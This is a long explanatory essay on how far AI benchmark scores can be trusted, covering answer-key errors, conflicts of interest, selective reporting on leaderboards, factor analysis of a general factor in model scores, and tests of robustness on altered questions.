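A question with a wrong official answer is likely to pass a filter that keeps only questions models fail, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong. Suppose that 5% of the 70,000 attempts, or 3,500, had a wrong official answer and that models were marked wrong on all of them. They would make up 27% of the 13,000 questions sent to human review. The true share could be quite different, since some attempts may have been new versions of the same question, but this kind of filter can turn a small error rate into a large one.

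The human reviewers could not be relied on to catch these errors. The organisers did not expect them to verify every solution in full, and The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* notes that the reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used one of those tools and some outside experts to check the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse blamed the exam's rule that the leading models had to get a question wrong for it to be included.

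The organisers then ran their own review of chemistry, biology and health questions, and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They used several reviewers per question and let the question writers respond. If one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question, the figure would have been 25%, much closer to FutureHouse's. They say this difference matters because sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others doubted. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam.

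A larger check, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models. The team went through all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 as written, repairing 1,143 and classing 689 as uncertain. A question could need repair because its official answer was wrong, but also because its wording was unclear or it left out an assumption. Many of the uncertain questions need a specialist whom the team didn't have. The results therefore don't show that almost three quarters of the official answers were wrong.

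Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the repaired exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong. The team used AI models to cross-check answers and suggest repairs, which could have inflated scores by shifting the new answers towards what models tend to say. Human experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk.

Filtering exaggerates how fast scores rise, but errors in the official answers lower scores. If 15% of those answers are wrong, someone who answered every question correctly would score about 85%. Live Science reports that human experts score around 90% in their own fields, which is hard to reconcile with experts disputing 15% of the exam's answers.

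In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the original exam in its index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the same two organisations. The best score on the new set, 68%, is 12.5 points above Claude Fable 5's score on the old one. If the refinement raised models' scores as much as Alibaba's repairs did, most of that difference comes from the change of exam.

Overall scores also depend on the mix of questions. Half of HLE-Diamond tests reasoning and half tests knowledge. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra both score 78% on the reasoning half, but Opus 5.5 scores 58% on the knowledge half and Astra 50%. Opus 5.5's four-point overall lead therefore comes entirely from the knowledge questions, and it would shrink if they made up a smaller share of the exam.

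### OpenAI's money and FrontierMath's problems

Epoch AI introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024, with problems by more than 60 mathematicians. Readers understood that the problems were secret so that AI companies couldn't train on them. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's funding became known only when the company announced a record score for its o3 model. Effective Altruism Forum user bruce traced the first public acknowledgement of the funding to a version of the FrontierMath paper dated 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3.

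Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI explained the silence in an online discussion, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing OpenAI's funding or its access to much, but not all, of the dataset. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. At that point Epoch AI had not yet finished a set of problems that OpenAI couldn't see, so nobody could use one to check o3's record.

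A company can benefit from seeing a test even if it keeps a promise not to train on it. It can compare several versions of a model on the questions and release the one that does best, or adjust the harness until the score goes up. It can also write thousands of similar problems and train on those. None of this requires bad faith, and some of it happens in ordinary product development.

In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI promised to tell the public about industry funding and access, and to tell future contributors before they take part. It also built the missing set of problems hidden from OpenAI. As described earlier, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on these problems than on those OpenAI can see, which is good evidence that access didn't inflate that model's score, but not evidence about o3's score in 2024.

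The funding was more embarrassing, but errors in the questions affected the scores more visibly. Epoch AI's June 2026 corrections dealt with errors in 42% of FrontierMath's problems. The benchmark now has 338 problems, including 43 in Tier 4. Specialists had written these problems with more care than most exam writers can take, so the faulty answer key in Humanity's Last Exam is not unusual.

### Meta's link to Humanity's Last Exam

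A conflict of interest arose after Humanity's Last Exam was released. Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, was one of the exam's senior supervisors. In June 2025 Meta bought a 49% stake in Scale AI and hired Wang to lead its AI work, so he now supervised models that were tested on the exam. Nature received the paper in May 2025 and accepted it in November. The published version lists Wang under Scale AI and declares no competing interests.

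A Meta model, Muse Spark, later scored 58.4%, the second-best result in one snapshot of LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. That is unremarkable for a leading developer, and Wang's move is not evidence that Meta had special help. Every company could study the public questions, but the private set only works as a check on overfitting if no developer sees it. The organisers could have removed much of the doubt by stating in the paper who had access to the private set after June 2025.

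### Tests built by the laboratories themselves

OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and in 2025 the company published a benchmark of such work, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built the tasks from their own work. Other professionals then compared a model's output with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The team found that leading models were improving roughly linearly and that the best were approaching experts in the quality of their work.

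The choice of occupations largely determines what the result means. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to select fields by their share of the economy. Their benchmark, GDPx, leaves out industries such as government and real estate and covers 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, including chip design and quantitative trading. This is a sensible way to track the most valuable uses of AI, but OpenAI's approach is better for a claim about "most economically valuable work", which a test that leaves out whole industries can't support.

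OpenAI has an interest in a test that shows its products doing professional work well. It also controls how much context each task supplies, and Patwardhan and colleagues report that extra context, more reasoning and better supporting software all raise scores. Outsiders can check some of this because OpenAI released 220 of the tasks and an automated grading service.

There is still a good case for letting laboratories build tests. Good questions are expensive. Humanity's Last Exam had a prize pool of $500,000, and FrontierMath relied on funding from OpenAI. Laboratories can pay experienced professionals, and they see how their own models fail in everyday use before anyone else does. A laboratory that wants to improve its models also has reason to find out where they are weak.

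Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) in November 2026. It contains 544 easy prompts, chosen partly because a leading model's failure on them would be surprising. The five best models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single try, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and closely related questions. A rival's model led with 92.4%, and none of Google's came first, as Rojas (2026) points out in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*. Google's decision to publish these results suggests that it was not only looking for flattering numbers.

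A result is more trustworthy when it goes against the interest of whoever built the benchmark. When a laboratory's own model wins on its own test, the score needs to be confirmed with hidden questions or by someone outside the laboratory.

### Private attempts on Chatbot Arena

Even a fair test can produce a misleading score if a company takes it many times and reports only the best result. On Chatbot Arena, a popular public leaderboard, a user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings much like those in chess. A lead of 100 points means that users are expected to prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time.

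*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, found that a few companies could test several unreleased models privately and publish only their preferred version's score. Meta, Google and Amazon were the main beneficiaries in the period it covered, and Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also entered several private versions on the site itself and found that this could give a developer an advantage even when the models were identical or nearly so.

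Luck and real differences between the versions can both contribute to such a gain. If ten identical models each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will on average be about 15 points above their true level. The ten versions may also differ in how much voters like them, and the company releases the one they like best. That model's higher rating then accurately reflects voters' preference, but the company has tuned its product to those voters, who may reward a friendly tone or a neat layout more than correct reasoning.

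The site's operators replied that they invite every developer to submit more models, and that nobody is treated unfairly just because another company runs more tests. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of favouritism if smaller developers had the same opportunity and knew about it, but it doesn't address the statistical complaint. If every company could try ten versions and hide nine, the ranking might be fair, but the published ratings would still tend to be too high. Publishing all ten ratings would fix this, as would rating the released model only on new votes.

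*Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) classes Chatbot Arena and Scale AI's leaderboards as private evaluation because outsiders can't see parts of the process. Secrecy keeps questions from leaking, but it makes this kind of selection harder to notice.

### Which scores a company announces

OpenAI opened its announcement of GPT-6 Astra with 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. It led with the higher of the two ARC-AGI-3 scores that ARC Prize reported for the model; the standard harness gave 62.7%. The opening paragraph, which is all that many readers see, left out Astra's weak result on Humanity's Last Exam, though OpenAI did publish it.

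Almost every leading developer can claim the top score on some benchmark. The index that Artificial Analysis released in October combines nine evaluations, and six models from five companies each lead at least one of them, so all five companies could truthfully have announced a world-best score in the same week. Claude Opus 5.5 leads three evaluations and GPT-6 Astra two, while models from Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot lead one each.

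A company can also choose which effort setting to report. Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the index at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest, but the highest setting costs about ten times as much per task. If a company quotes the highest setting's score next to the lowest setting's price, it describes a combination that no customer can buy.

Combining many tests into one index makes it harder to pick a favourite test, but somebody still has to choose which tests to include. For the October version of its index, Artificial Analysis added two tests, upgraded three and removed three, including its own version of GDPval. The best open-weight model (one whose developer lets anyone download it) was 3 points behind the leader on the old index and 12 points behind on the new one. On the new index that model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were not yet available. The best models already available to download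 were 26 points behind. The new index includes harder scientific tasks, on which open-weight models do poorly, and 60% of it now uses private questions or answers. Neither figure is wrong, but a newspaper that compared the 3 with the 12 might report that open models had suddenly fallen behind.

A reader can do a rough check on any launch by seeing whether the new announcement includes the benchmarks the company featured for its previous model. A company may have honest reasons to drop one, such as saturation or a faulty answer key. But if the old benchmark still distinguishes between models and the company has stopped reporting it, the new score was probably disappointing.

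### A review of 445 benchmarks

The cases so far involve famous tests, which attract more scrutiny than most. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean and colleagues (2025) looked at ordinary practice. They searched the proceedings of leading machine learning and language processing conferences for papers on language model benchmarks, and kept 445. A team of 29 experts then read each paper and recorded what its authors claimed to measure and how they supported the claim.

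About 78% of the papers defined the ability they set out to measure, but researchers don't broadly agree on roughly half of those definitions. "Reasoning" is typical, since two benchmarks with that label can test quite different things, and a company can cite whichever one its model does better on.

Only about 16% of the papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates when comparing models. Suppose two models take a 200-question exam and score 90% and 87%. If their results are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 3.2 points, so the 3-point gap could easily be due to chance. Comparing the models question by question would be more precise, but few readers can do this because papers often print only the totals. The problem gets worse as tests get harder and shorter. On the 40 physics questions in the October index, GPT-6 Astra leads GPT-6.1 Sol by 72% to 69%, a difference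 of about one question.

The review covers papers accepted at conferences, so it doesn't show how often companies make these mistakes in their own announcements. Unlike launch pages, conference papers have to satisfy outside reviewers. Humanity's Last Exam did better than most on both counts. It stated what a high score would and would not show, and it gave a margin of error for every model's accuracy, such as 25.3% ± 1.7 for GPT-5. That margin covers only chance variation, and the disputed answers could shift the score by several times as much.

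## Whether high scores on many tests show general intelligence

Leading models would still do well on a wide range of tests if every benchmark had a correct answer key and every company published all its results. Enthusiasts can fairly say that this pattern doesn't depend on picking favourable tests. People who do well on many different mental tests usually do well at other things too, and psychologists have studied why for more than a century. Researchers have applied the psychologists' methods to AI models and found that models' scores on different tests correlate even more strongly than people's do.

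### The assumptions behind each step

Validity theory is the part of psychological testing that deals with which conclusions a score can support. Freiesleben and Zezulka follow a version in which no test is valid by itself, and only a particular conclusion from its scores can be. They write this as

M ∧ A → I

which means that a measurement M, together with assumptions A, supports an inference I. Larger conclusions need more assumptions. The table applies their scheme to the invented exam in scientific reasoning on which a model scored 90%.

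| Step | Conclusion about the model | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | It would score about 90% on more questions of the same kind | The questions are a large random sample, and the model did not train on them |
| Extrapolation | It would do about as well on other tests of scientific reasoning | The score holds up when the questions, subjects and scoring rules change |
| Conceptualisation | It is good at scientific reasoning | The tests cover the essential parts of scientific reasoning, and the scoring rewards doing it well |
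| Theorisation | It has a general intelligence that produces these scores | Researchers have a sound theory of what that intelligence is, how it relates to other abilities and which results reveal it |

Evidence sometimes supports a modest version of a conclusion but not the full one. ImageNet is a set of pictures that models sort into 1,000 classes. When researchers built a new version by the original method, models scored about 11% to 14% lower on the new pictures but ranked in the same order. A stable ranking like this can show that models are improving, but not that they are near human level, because that depends on how good each model is rather than how it compares with other models.

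Freiesleben and Zezulka compare the steps to the spans of a bridge, which fails if any one gives way. For general intelligence, theorisation is probably the weakest step. Psychologists needed decades to develop theories of human cognition, and it is still unclear how closely the processes inside a language model resemble those of human cognition.

### Sound steps that don't join

Reynolds adds that a chain of inferences can fail even when each step is sound. Suppose a model answers 90% of a set of legal questions correctly, and a separate study finds that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos written by a product built on that model. Even if both findings are true, they don't show that the lawyers' finished memos are nearly always right, because neither measures how often the product leaves out an important case. If it does so in 20% of memos, and nobody checks for missing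 cases, then a fifth of the finished memos are defective.

A high score on the general factor, or *g*, does not by itself show that an AI model would be good at most jobs. Models' scores on different tests rise and fall together, and *g* is a single statistical quantity that accounts for much of this pattern. Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that, among people, *g* strongly predicts job performance and educational attainment. A common argument combines these findings to conclude that a model with a high *g* should be good at most jobs. Both findings have good evidence behind them, but they concern different test takers and different tests, so the two factors may not be the same quantity. The argument also needs evidence that the factor found among models predicts how well those models do jobs.

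Combining two studies can mislead even when they match in every respect. Lawyers might catch an average of 90% of the errors in drafts from several systems, but far fewer of the errors made by the best system, because its mistakes are subtler. Using the 90% average would then make that system look safer than it is.

Reynolds uses "projectibility" for the question of whether a particular step from observed cases to unobserved ones is justified. The term comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who invented the word "grue" to show how hard the question is. An object is grue if someone examines it before a certain date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined before that date is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the second hypothesis implies that any emerald not examined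 before that date is blue.

A model that has passed exams in law, mathematics and coding may be generally capable, or it may just be good at short, self-contained questions in familiar formats. We can't tell which by asking more questions of the same kind, even on ten new subjects, as with the rival descriptions of legal skill mentioned earlier.

### How factor analysis works

The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests tend to rise and fall together. Factor analysis is a way to measure how far a single quantity could account for this. It starts from a table of correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores move together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Suppose that many models take three tests, with these results:

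| | Law | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Mathematics | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Coding | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 |

The simplest explanation is that each score is partly due to a common factor:

x = λg + e

Here *x* is a model's score on one test, measured in standard deviations above or below the average model, and *g* is the model's position on the common factor, measured the same way. The test's loading, λ, describes how strongly its scores follow the factor. The remainder, *e*, is the part of the score specific to that model on that test, including luck.

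If the remainders are unrelated, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings, so the loadings can be calculated from the table. For law, λ² = 0.72 × 0.63 ÷ 0.56 = 0.81, so the loading is 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for mathematics and 0.7 for coding. A model one standard deviation above average on *g* should score 0.7 standard deviations above average in coding. If it scores only 0.4 above, its remainder is −0.3.

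Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variance (a measure of how widely the scores spread) that the factor explains. The shares are 81% for law, 64% for mathematics and 49% for coding, or about 65% on average. Some researchers use a related method, principal component analysis, which doesn't separate out the variance specific to each test. For this table it gives an average share of 76%, so percentages from the two methods aren't directly comparable.

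The calculation uses only the differences between models. If every model's score on all three tests fell by 30 points, the correlations, the loadings and the 65% would stay the same. A strong general factor can therefore appear whether all the models are far worse than people or far better.

### General factors in AI models

The best-known early study is Ilić and Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023). The final version uses results from March 2024 for 591 models on 12 tests, most from the MMLU exam. Every pair of tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in human studies. The tests' loadings on it averaged 0.81.

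These results do not show that models are more general than people. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests were narrower than a full human intelligence test and included nothing on spatial ability. The tests had a median of 300 questions, so luck affected the scores less. On the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63, still higher than the human figure. Ilić and Gignac called the result "artificial general ability" instead of AGI, and left open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, like that of a student who has studied a lot.

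*AGI* usually refers to a level of ability. A general factor is a pattern of correlations among test scores, and psychologists find it among people at every level of ability. Much of the public debate is about how capable models are, which Ilić and Gignac's result does not establish.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. The paper calls this strong evidence for a general capability, but also a limitation of current evaluation, because many benchmarks seem to measure the same thing.

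Krakauer asked whether the factor changes over time. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores were missing. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks, and the main component explained 90% of the variance in their scores. He then split the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks. To check what chance alone would produce, he shuffled each benchmark's scores among the models, which removed any real connection between benchmarks. The last column of the table shows the results of this check.

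| Release date | Models | Share explained by the main component | Share that shuffled scores exceed one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 64% |
| After September 2024 | 4 | 64% | Not calculable |

Krakauer sees this as the rise and fall of general intelligence in AI. He says companies first improved everything at once by building larger models, and then specialised. The evidence for a fall is weak. Shuffled scores from seven models can reach 64% by chance, so we can conclude little from the same figure for four models, and he concedes that four are too few to confirm a second factor. Saturation may also have lowered the correlations, because luck makes up more of the small differences that remain on a saturated benchmark.

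One measure estimates how many separate dimensions a set of scores contains. Five unrelated benchmarks would count as 5, and five perfectly correlated ones would count as 1. Krakauer's five benchmarks counted as about 1.2 for the models of 2023 and early 2024, and 1.6 for those of mid-2024. A launch page with five high scores on tests like these therefore gives little more information than a page with one or two.

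### What else could produce the factor

The general factor in AI test scores could reflect the scale of training. A company that spends more on training usually gets a larger model that has seen more text of every kind, and its scores rise on all kinds of tests. A similar factor would appear in a count of the books on each subject in a thousand libraries. Large libraries have more books than small ones on law, chemistry and gardening, so the count would show a strong general factor, which would be the size of the library.

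Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested this idea on 4,395 models from a public leaderboard. The scores came from 19 sets of multiple-choice questions, on tasks such as detecting sarcasm and keeping track of shuffled objects. In a standard analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance explained by all the factors. Kearns suspected that this factor mostly reflected the number of parameters in each model. A new analysis allowed size to influence each ability and converted the scores to a logistic scale, which stretches out differences near the top and bottom. It produced three factors in place of the dominant one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the explained variance.

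The change of scale, rather than the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. When Kearns converted the scores without adjusting for size, the split was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. Size did account for 47% of the variation in the original factor, and adjusting for it lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. That is still a substantial correlation among models of similar size.

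General intelligence could still explain high scores on many tests even if those scores rise with model size. A larger network might have more of a single general ability that raises every score, or it might just have more separate skills. Both would produce a factor in the scores that tracks size. An experiment could help distinguish these possibilities by training a model further on one kind of task and checking whether it also improves on unrelated ones.

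A general factor can appear even if no general ability exists, as Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916. Suppose that models have 100 unrelated skills, and that each test draws equally on 80 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests then share about 64 skills, so their scores correlate at about 64 ÷ 80, or 0.8. That is higher than the average correlation Ilić and Gignac found. Shared training data could have a similar effect, since most developers use overlapping collections of web text.

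Differences in release date also inflate the factor. If researchers tested children aged 4 to 18 as one group, the older ones would do better at nearly everything, so the correlations would be much higher than among children of the same age. Krakauer found that release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each of his five benchmarks. After he removed this trend, the main component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77% and all the correlations stayed positive, so progress over time explains some of the factor but not most of it.

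The result also depends on which tests researchers include. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the main component's share dropped from 90% to 62%, though part of the drop may be because only nine models had complete results. MMLU-Pro scores had almost no correlation (0.04) with scores on a coding test. Adding near-copies of the same test would raise the share.

Factor analysis would find the same strong general factor whether or not all models shared a serious weakness. If every model scores zero on a test, the scores don't vary, so the test can't correlate with other tests and researchers have to leave it out. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing long-term memories in the ten-ability definition of AGI.

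### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same test, including early models that would score zero on today's exams and recent ones that would get nearly everything right on the old exams. They fitted 1,324 scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, to this formula:

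score = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The models in between link old models to new ones, because they were tested on some of the same benchmarks as each.

Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the formula's predictions, so the zero point is arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all of these numbers and halving every α leaves the predictions the same. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, the large set of pronoun puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and an α of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The formula then predicts that GPT-4 would score 83% on WinoGrande, fairly close to its actual 87.5%.

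The published index uses a different scale. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, it sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Unlike on an IQ scale, 100 is not the human average, and the method doesn't establish where the human average would be. A score of 200 would mean only that a model was as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above a model at 100, so the score alone couldn't show whether the model was superintelligent.

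*FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark for computer science research, uses an adapted version of the method. It scores AI agents by whether they beat a human-written solution, and sets the score of the model Kimi K2.7 at zero. The human solution has no score because it can't beat itself, so the resulting index ranks only the agents.

Researchers could put people on such a scale by giving them the same benchmarks and treating each person as another model, but one number might describe people badly. If an ordinary adult did better than most models on simple visual games and much worse on questions about organic chemistry, the adult's position would depend mainly on how many benchmarks of each kind the index included. The top of the scale is also uncertain. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models had done well on them yet.

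The index is a partial answer to Brock's objection that intelligence doesn't come in amounts, because the formula translates a one-unit gap into a definite predicted change in scores on a given benchmark. But the index measures how well a model does on a particular set of tests, and whether it also measures intelligence depends on the steps in the validity table.

### The case from prediction

Enthusiasts reasonably reply that a common factor is useful if it predicts how models will do on tests they haven't taken, even if it isn't a single thing inside each model. There is decent evidence that it does predict this.

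Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with time horizons, which measure how long skilled people need for the tasks a model can complete at a given success rate. They fitted the relation on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data for the same comparison explained a median of 62%. FrontierMath scores explained 97%, more than the combined estimates did, but that result rests on only about ten models.

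*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared Epoch AI's index with another index built from a different set of benchmarks. The two indexes correlated at 0.95 across 118 model versions. Psychologists have found similarly close agreement between general factors from different sets of human tests.

Kearns ran a stricter test, leaving out each of the 19 tasks in turn, estimating the models' abilities from the other 18, and using these to predict how the top fifth of models would do on the missing task. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 3.56 for predictions based only on the number of parameters. An older method that uses principal components got 1.47, not significantly different from Kearns's result. Both methods therefore captured something useful that the number of parameters didn't.

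These results justify more confidence than any single exam does. A model that tops many existing benchmarks will probably also do well on the next one of a similar kind. But newer models tend to have both higher capability estimates and longer time horizons, which accounts for some of the agreement between the two measures. The tests in Kearns's experiment were also all multiple-choice. Predicting scores on a nineteenth such test from eighteen others is evidence that results extrapolate to similar tests, but it is much weaker evidence about work that takes months or has no agreed answer.

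Even among benchmarks, a single number doesn't fit some results well. Claude models did better than Ho and colleagues' formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, where Gemini models did better than predicted. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not reliably do better on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), where people vote on models' answers. They take this as evidence against intelligence tests. It could equally be evidence against the votes, since voters may favor a friendly tone.

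Dhar and colleagues mainly propose measuring generality directly, as a model's expected performance over a wide range of tasks, instead of looking for an inner quantity called intelligence. They would also look at how success changes with difficulty. Two models can have the same average when one fails only on trivial tasks and the other only on the hardest, and a user would want to know which tasks each model fails. Someone would still have to choose the range of tasks, but that choice would at least be visible.

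Their approach fits the debate about superintelligence rather well, because Bostrom's definition doesn't require a general factor. A machine with a thousand unrelated skills, each far beyond the best human's, would be superintelligent by his definition even if improving one skill never helped another. A group of weak models, by contrast, can have a very strong general factor. The factor matters more for forecasts, because if abilities rise together, progress on existing tests is a reason to expect progress on untested abilities.

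### Tests made for people

Human intelligence tests seem to offer an easy way to place machines on a human scale, because they come with norms, which are tables of how large samples of people scored. About one person in 2,300 has an IQ of 150 or higher. If a model gave as many right answers as a person with an IQ of 150, it would be natural to say the model had that IQ too.

The norms are based on people's scores, though, and the meaning of a score depends on how the test taker got it. In a digit-span test, an examiner reads out a list of digits and the test taker repeats it from memory. Most adults manage about seven, so a person who could repeat 50 would have an extraordinary memory. A language model can repeat hundreds because the whole list is still in its input. Its score therefore doesn't measure short-term memory the way a person's does, even though human norms would place it far above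 the normal range.

Psychologists check for this problem even between groups of people, such as speakers of different languages. They ask whether two test takers with the same underlying ability would get the same score regardless of group, a property called measurement invariance. There are good reasons to doubt that this property holds between people and machines. For example, NIST found that the difficulty writers assigned to science questions was only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models.

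Ilić and Gignac sorted their tests into four groups taken from a theory of human abilities, including reasoning and mathematical knowledge, but the model they built on these groups failed to produce a usable result. Their correlation table suggests that some of the labels fit badly. A valid mathematics test should correlate more strongly with other mathematics tests than with tests of something else. Yet two sets of questions from the same elementary mathematics exam, one labelled as reasoning and the other as mathematical skill, correlated at only 0.35, while the reasoning set correlated at 0.68 with questions about health. Both mathematics sets were short, so chance lowered the 0.35 somewhat, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

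Reynolds describes a study in which Jung and colleagues gave language models questionnaires that psychologists use to measure people's attitudes. The models' answers showed the correlations that the theory predicts, such as higher sexism scores going with higher racism scores. But when the researchers ranked the models by their behavior on matching practical tasks, the order was different, and for sexism and racism it ran in the opposite direction. The result may not carry over to ability tests, since a model may describe itself badly and still answer a mathematics question well. But the study does show that scores from human tests can have the right pattern of correlations and still put models in the wrong order.

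Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that researchers should not simply apply human tests to language models, though they think the methods behind those tests are worth borrowing. Researchers can avoid much of the difficulty by comparing people and models directly on a task that matters for its own sake, such as finding the faults in a contract. If the model finds more of the faults than experienced lawyers do, it is better at that task, regardless of how it would score on an IQ test.

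## Whether scores hold up on altered tests and in real work

A model that passes an exam on contract law may have learned to answer the exam's questions without gaining the useful skill of finding faults in a real contract. Researchers can check by changing the questions while testing the same skill, or by giving the model the work that the exam is supposed to represent.

### New questions of the same kind

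The drop of 11% to 14% on new ImageNet pictures, mentioned earlier, comes from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), by Benjamin Recht and three colleagues. They collected 10,000 new pictures, following the original method as closely as they could. The newest models lost slightly less than the others, and a lead of 10 points on the old pictures became about 11 on the new ones. This suggests that researchers had not gradually tuned their models to the old pictures over years of competition, because the newest models should then have lost the most.

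Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were a little harder. The lost accuracy came back when they chose pictures that more human labellers had matched to the right class. A subtle difference in picture selection could therefore move scores by more than ten points without any leak.

Leaks were a more serious worry for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI published in 2021, because language models learn from web text. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems of matching difficulty, without help from AI. Some models scored up to 13 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, or up to 8 points lower in a revised version of the paper. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops,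 which suggests that they had partly memorised it. The scores of the leading GPT, Claude and Gemini models of the time dropped little or not at all.

Results on GSM1k gave some support to the criticism that exams test only memory, but just for the weaker models. Even the models that had memorised the most still solved many of GSM1k's new problems.

### Changed numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on these versions, but the loss ranged from 0.3 points for GPT-4o to 9.2 for a small Mistral model.

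Adding an irrelevant detail lowered scores more. One problem asks how many kiwis a man picked over three days and mentions that five of them were a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted the five. OpenAI's o1-preview lost 17.5 points on problems like this, and the most affected model lost about 65. This is decent evidence that 2024 models were fragile, but people make similar mistakes. Around 1980, French researchers told schoolchildren how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked how old the captain was. Many of the children answered by adding the two numbers.

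In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues wrote two new versions of each of 279 hard competition problems. The first could still be solved by the original method, while the second looked almost the same but needed a different one. On the second version, o1-mini lost about 16 points and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking about 13. Some models applied the original method anyway, which is a subtler failure than remembering an answer. But the second version requires different skills, so part of the drop may only mean that the new problems were harder.

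Current models are more robust but still uneven, as Humanity's First Exam showed when it required them to succeed consistently. A model with a steady 3% error rate would get five questions in a row right about 86% of the time, which is close to the best models' average. A drop of this size can therefore occur without memorised answers, but it still matters to anyone who wants to leave a model unsupervised.

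### The Illusion of Thinking dispute

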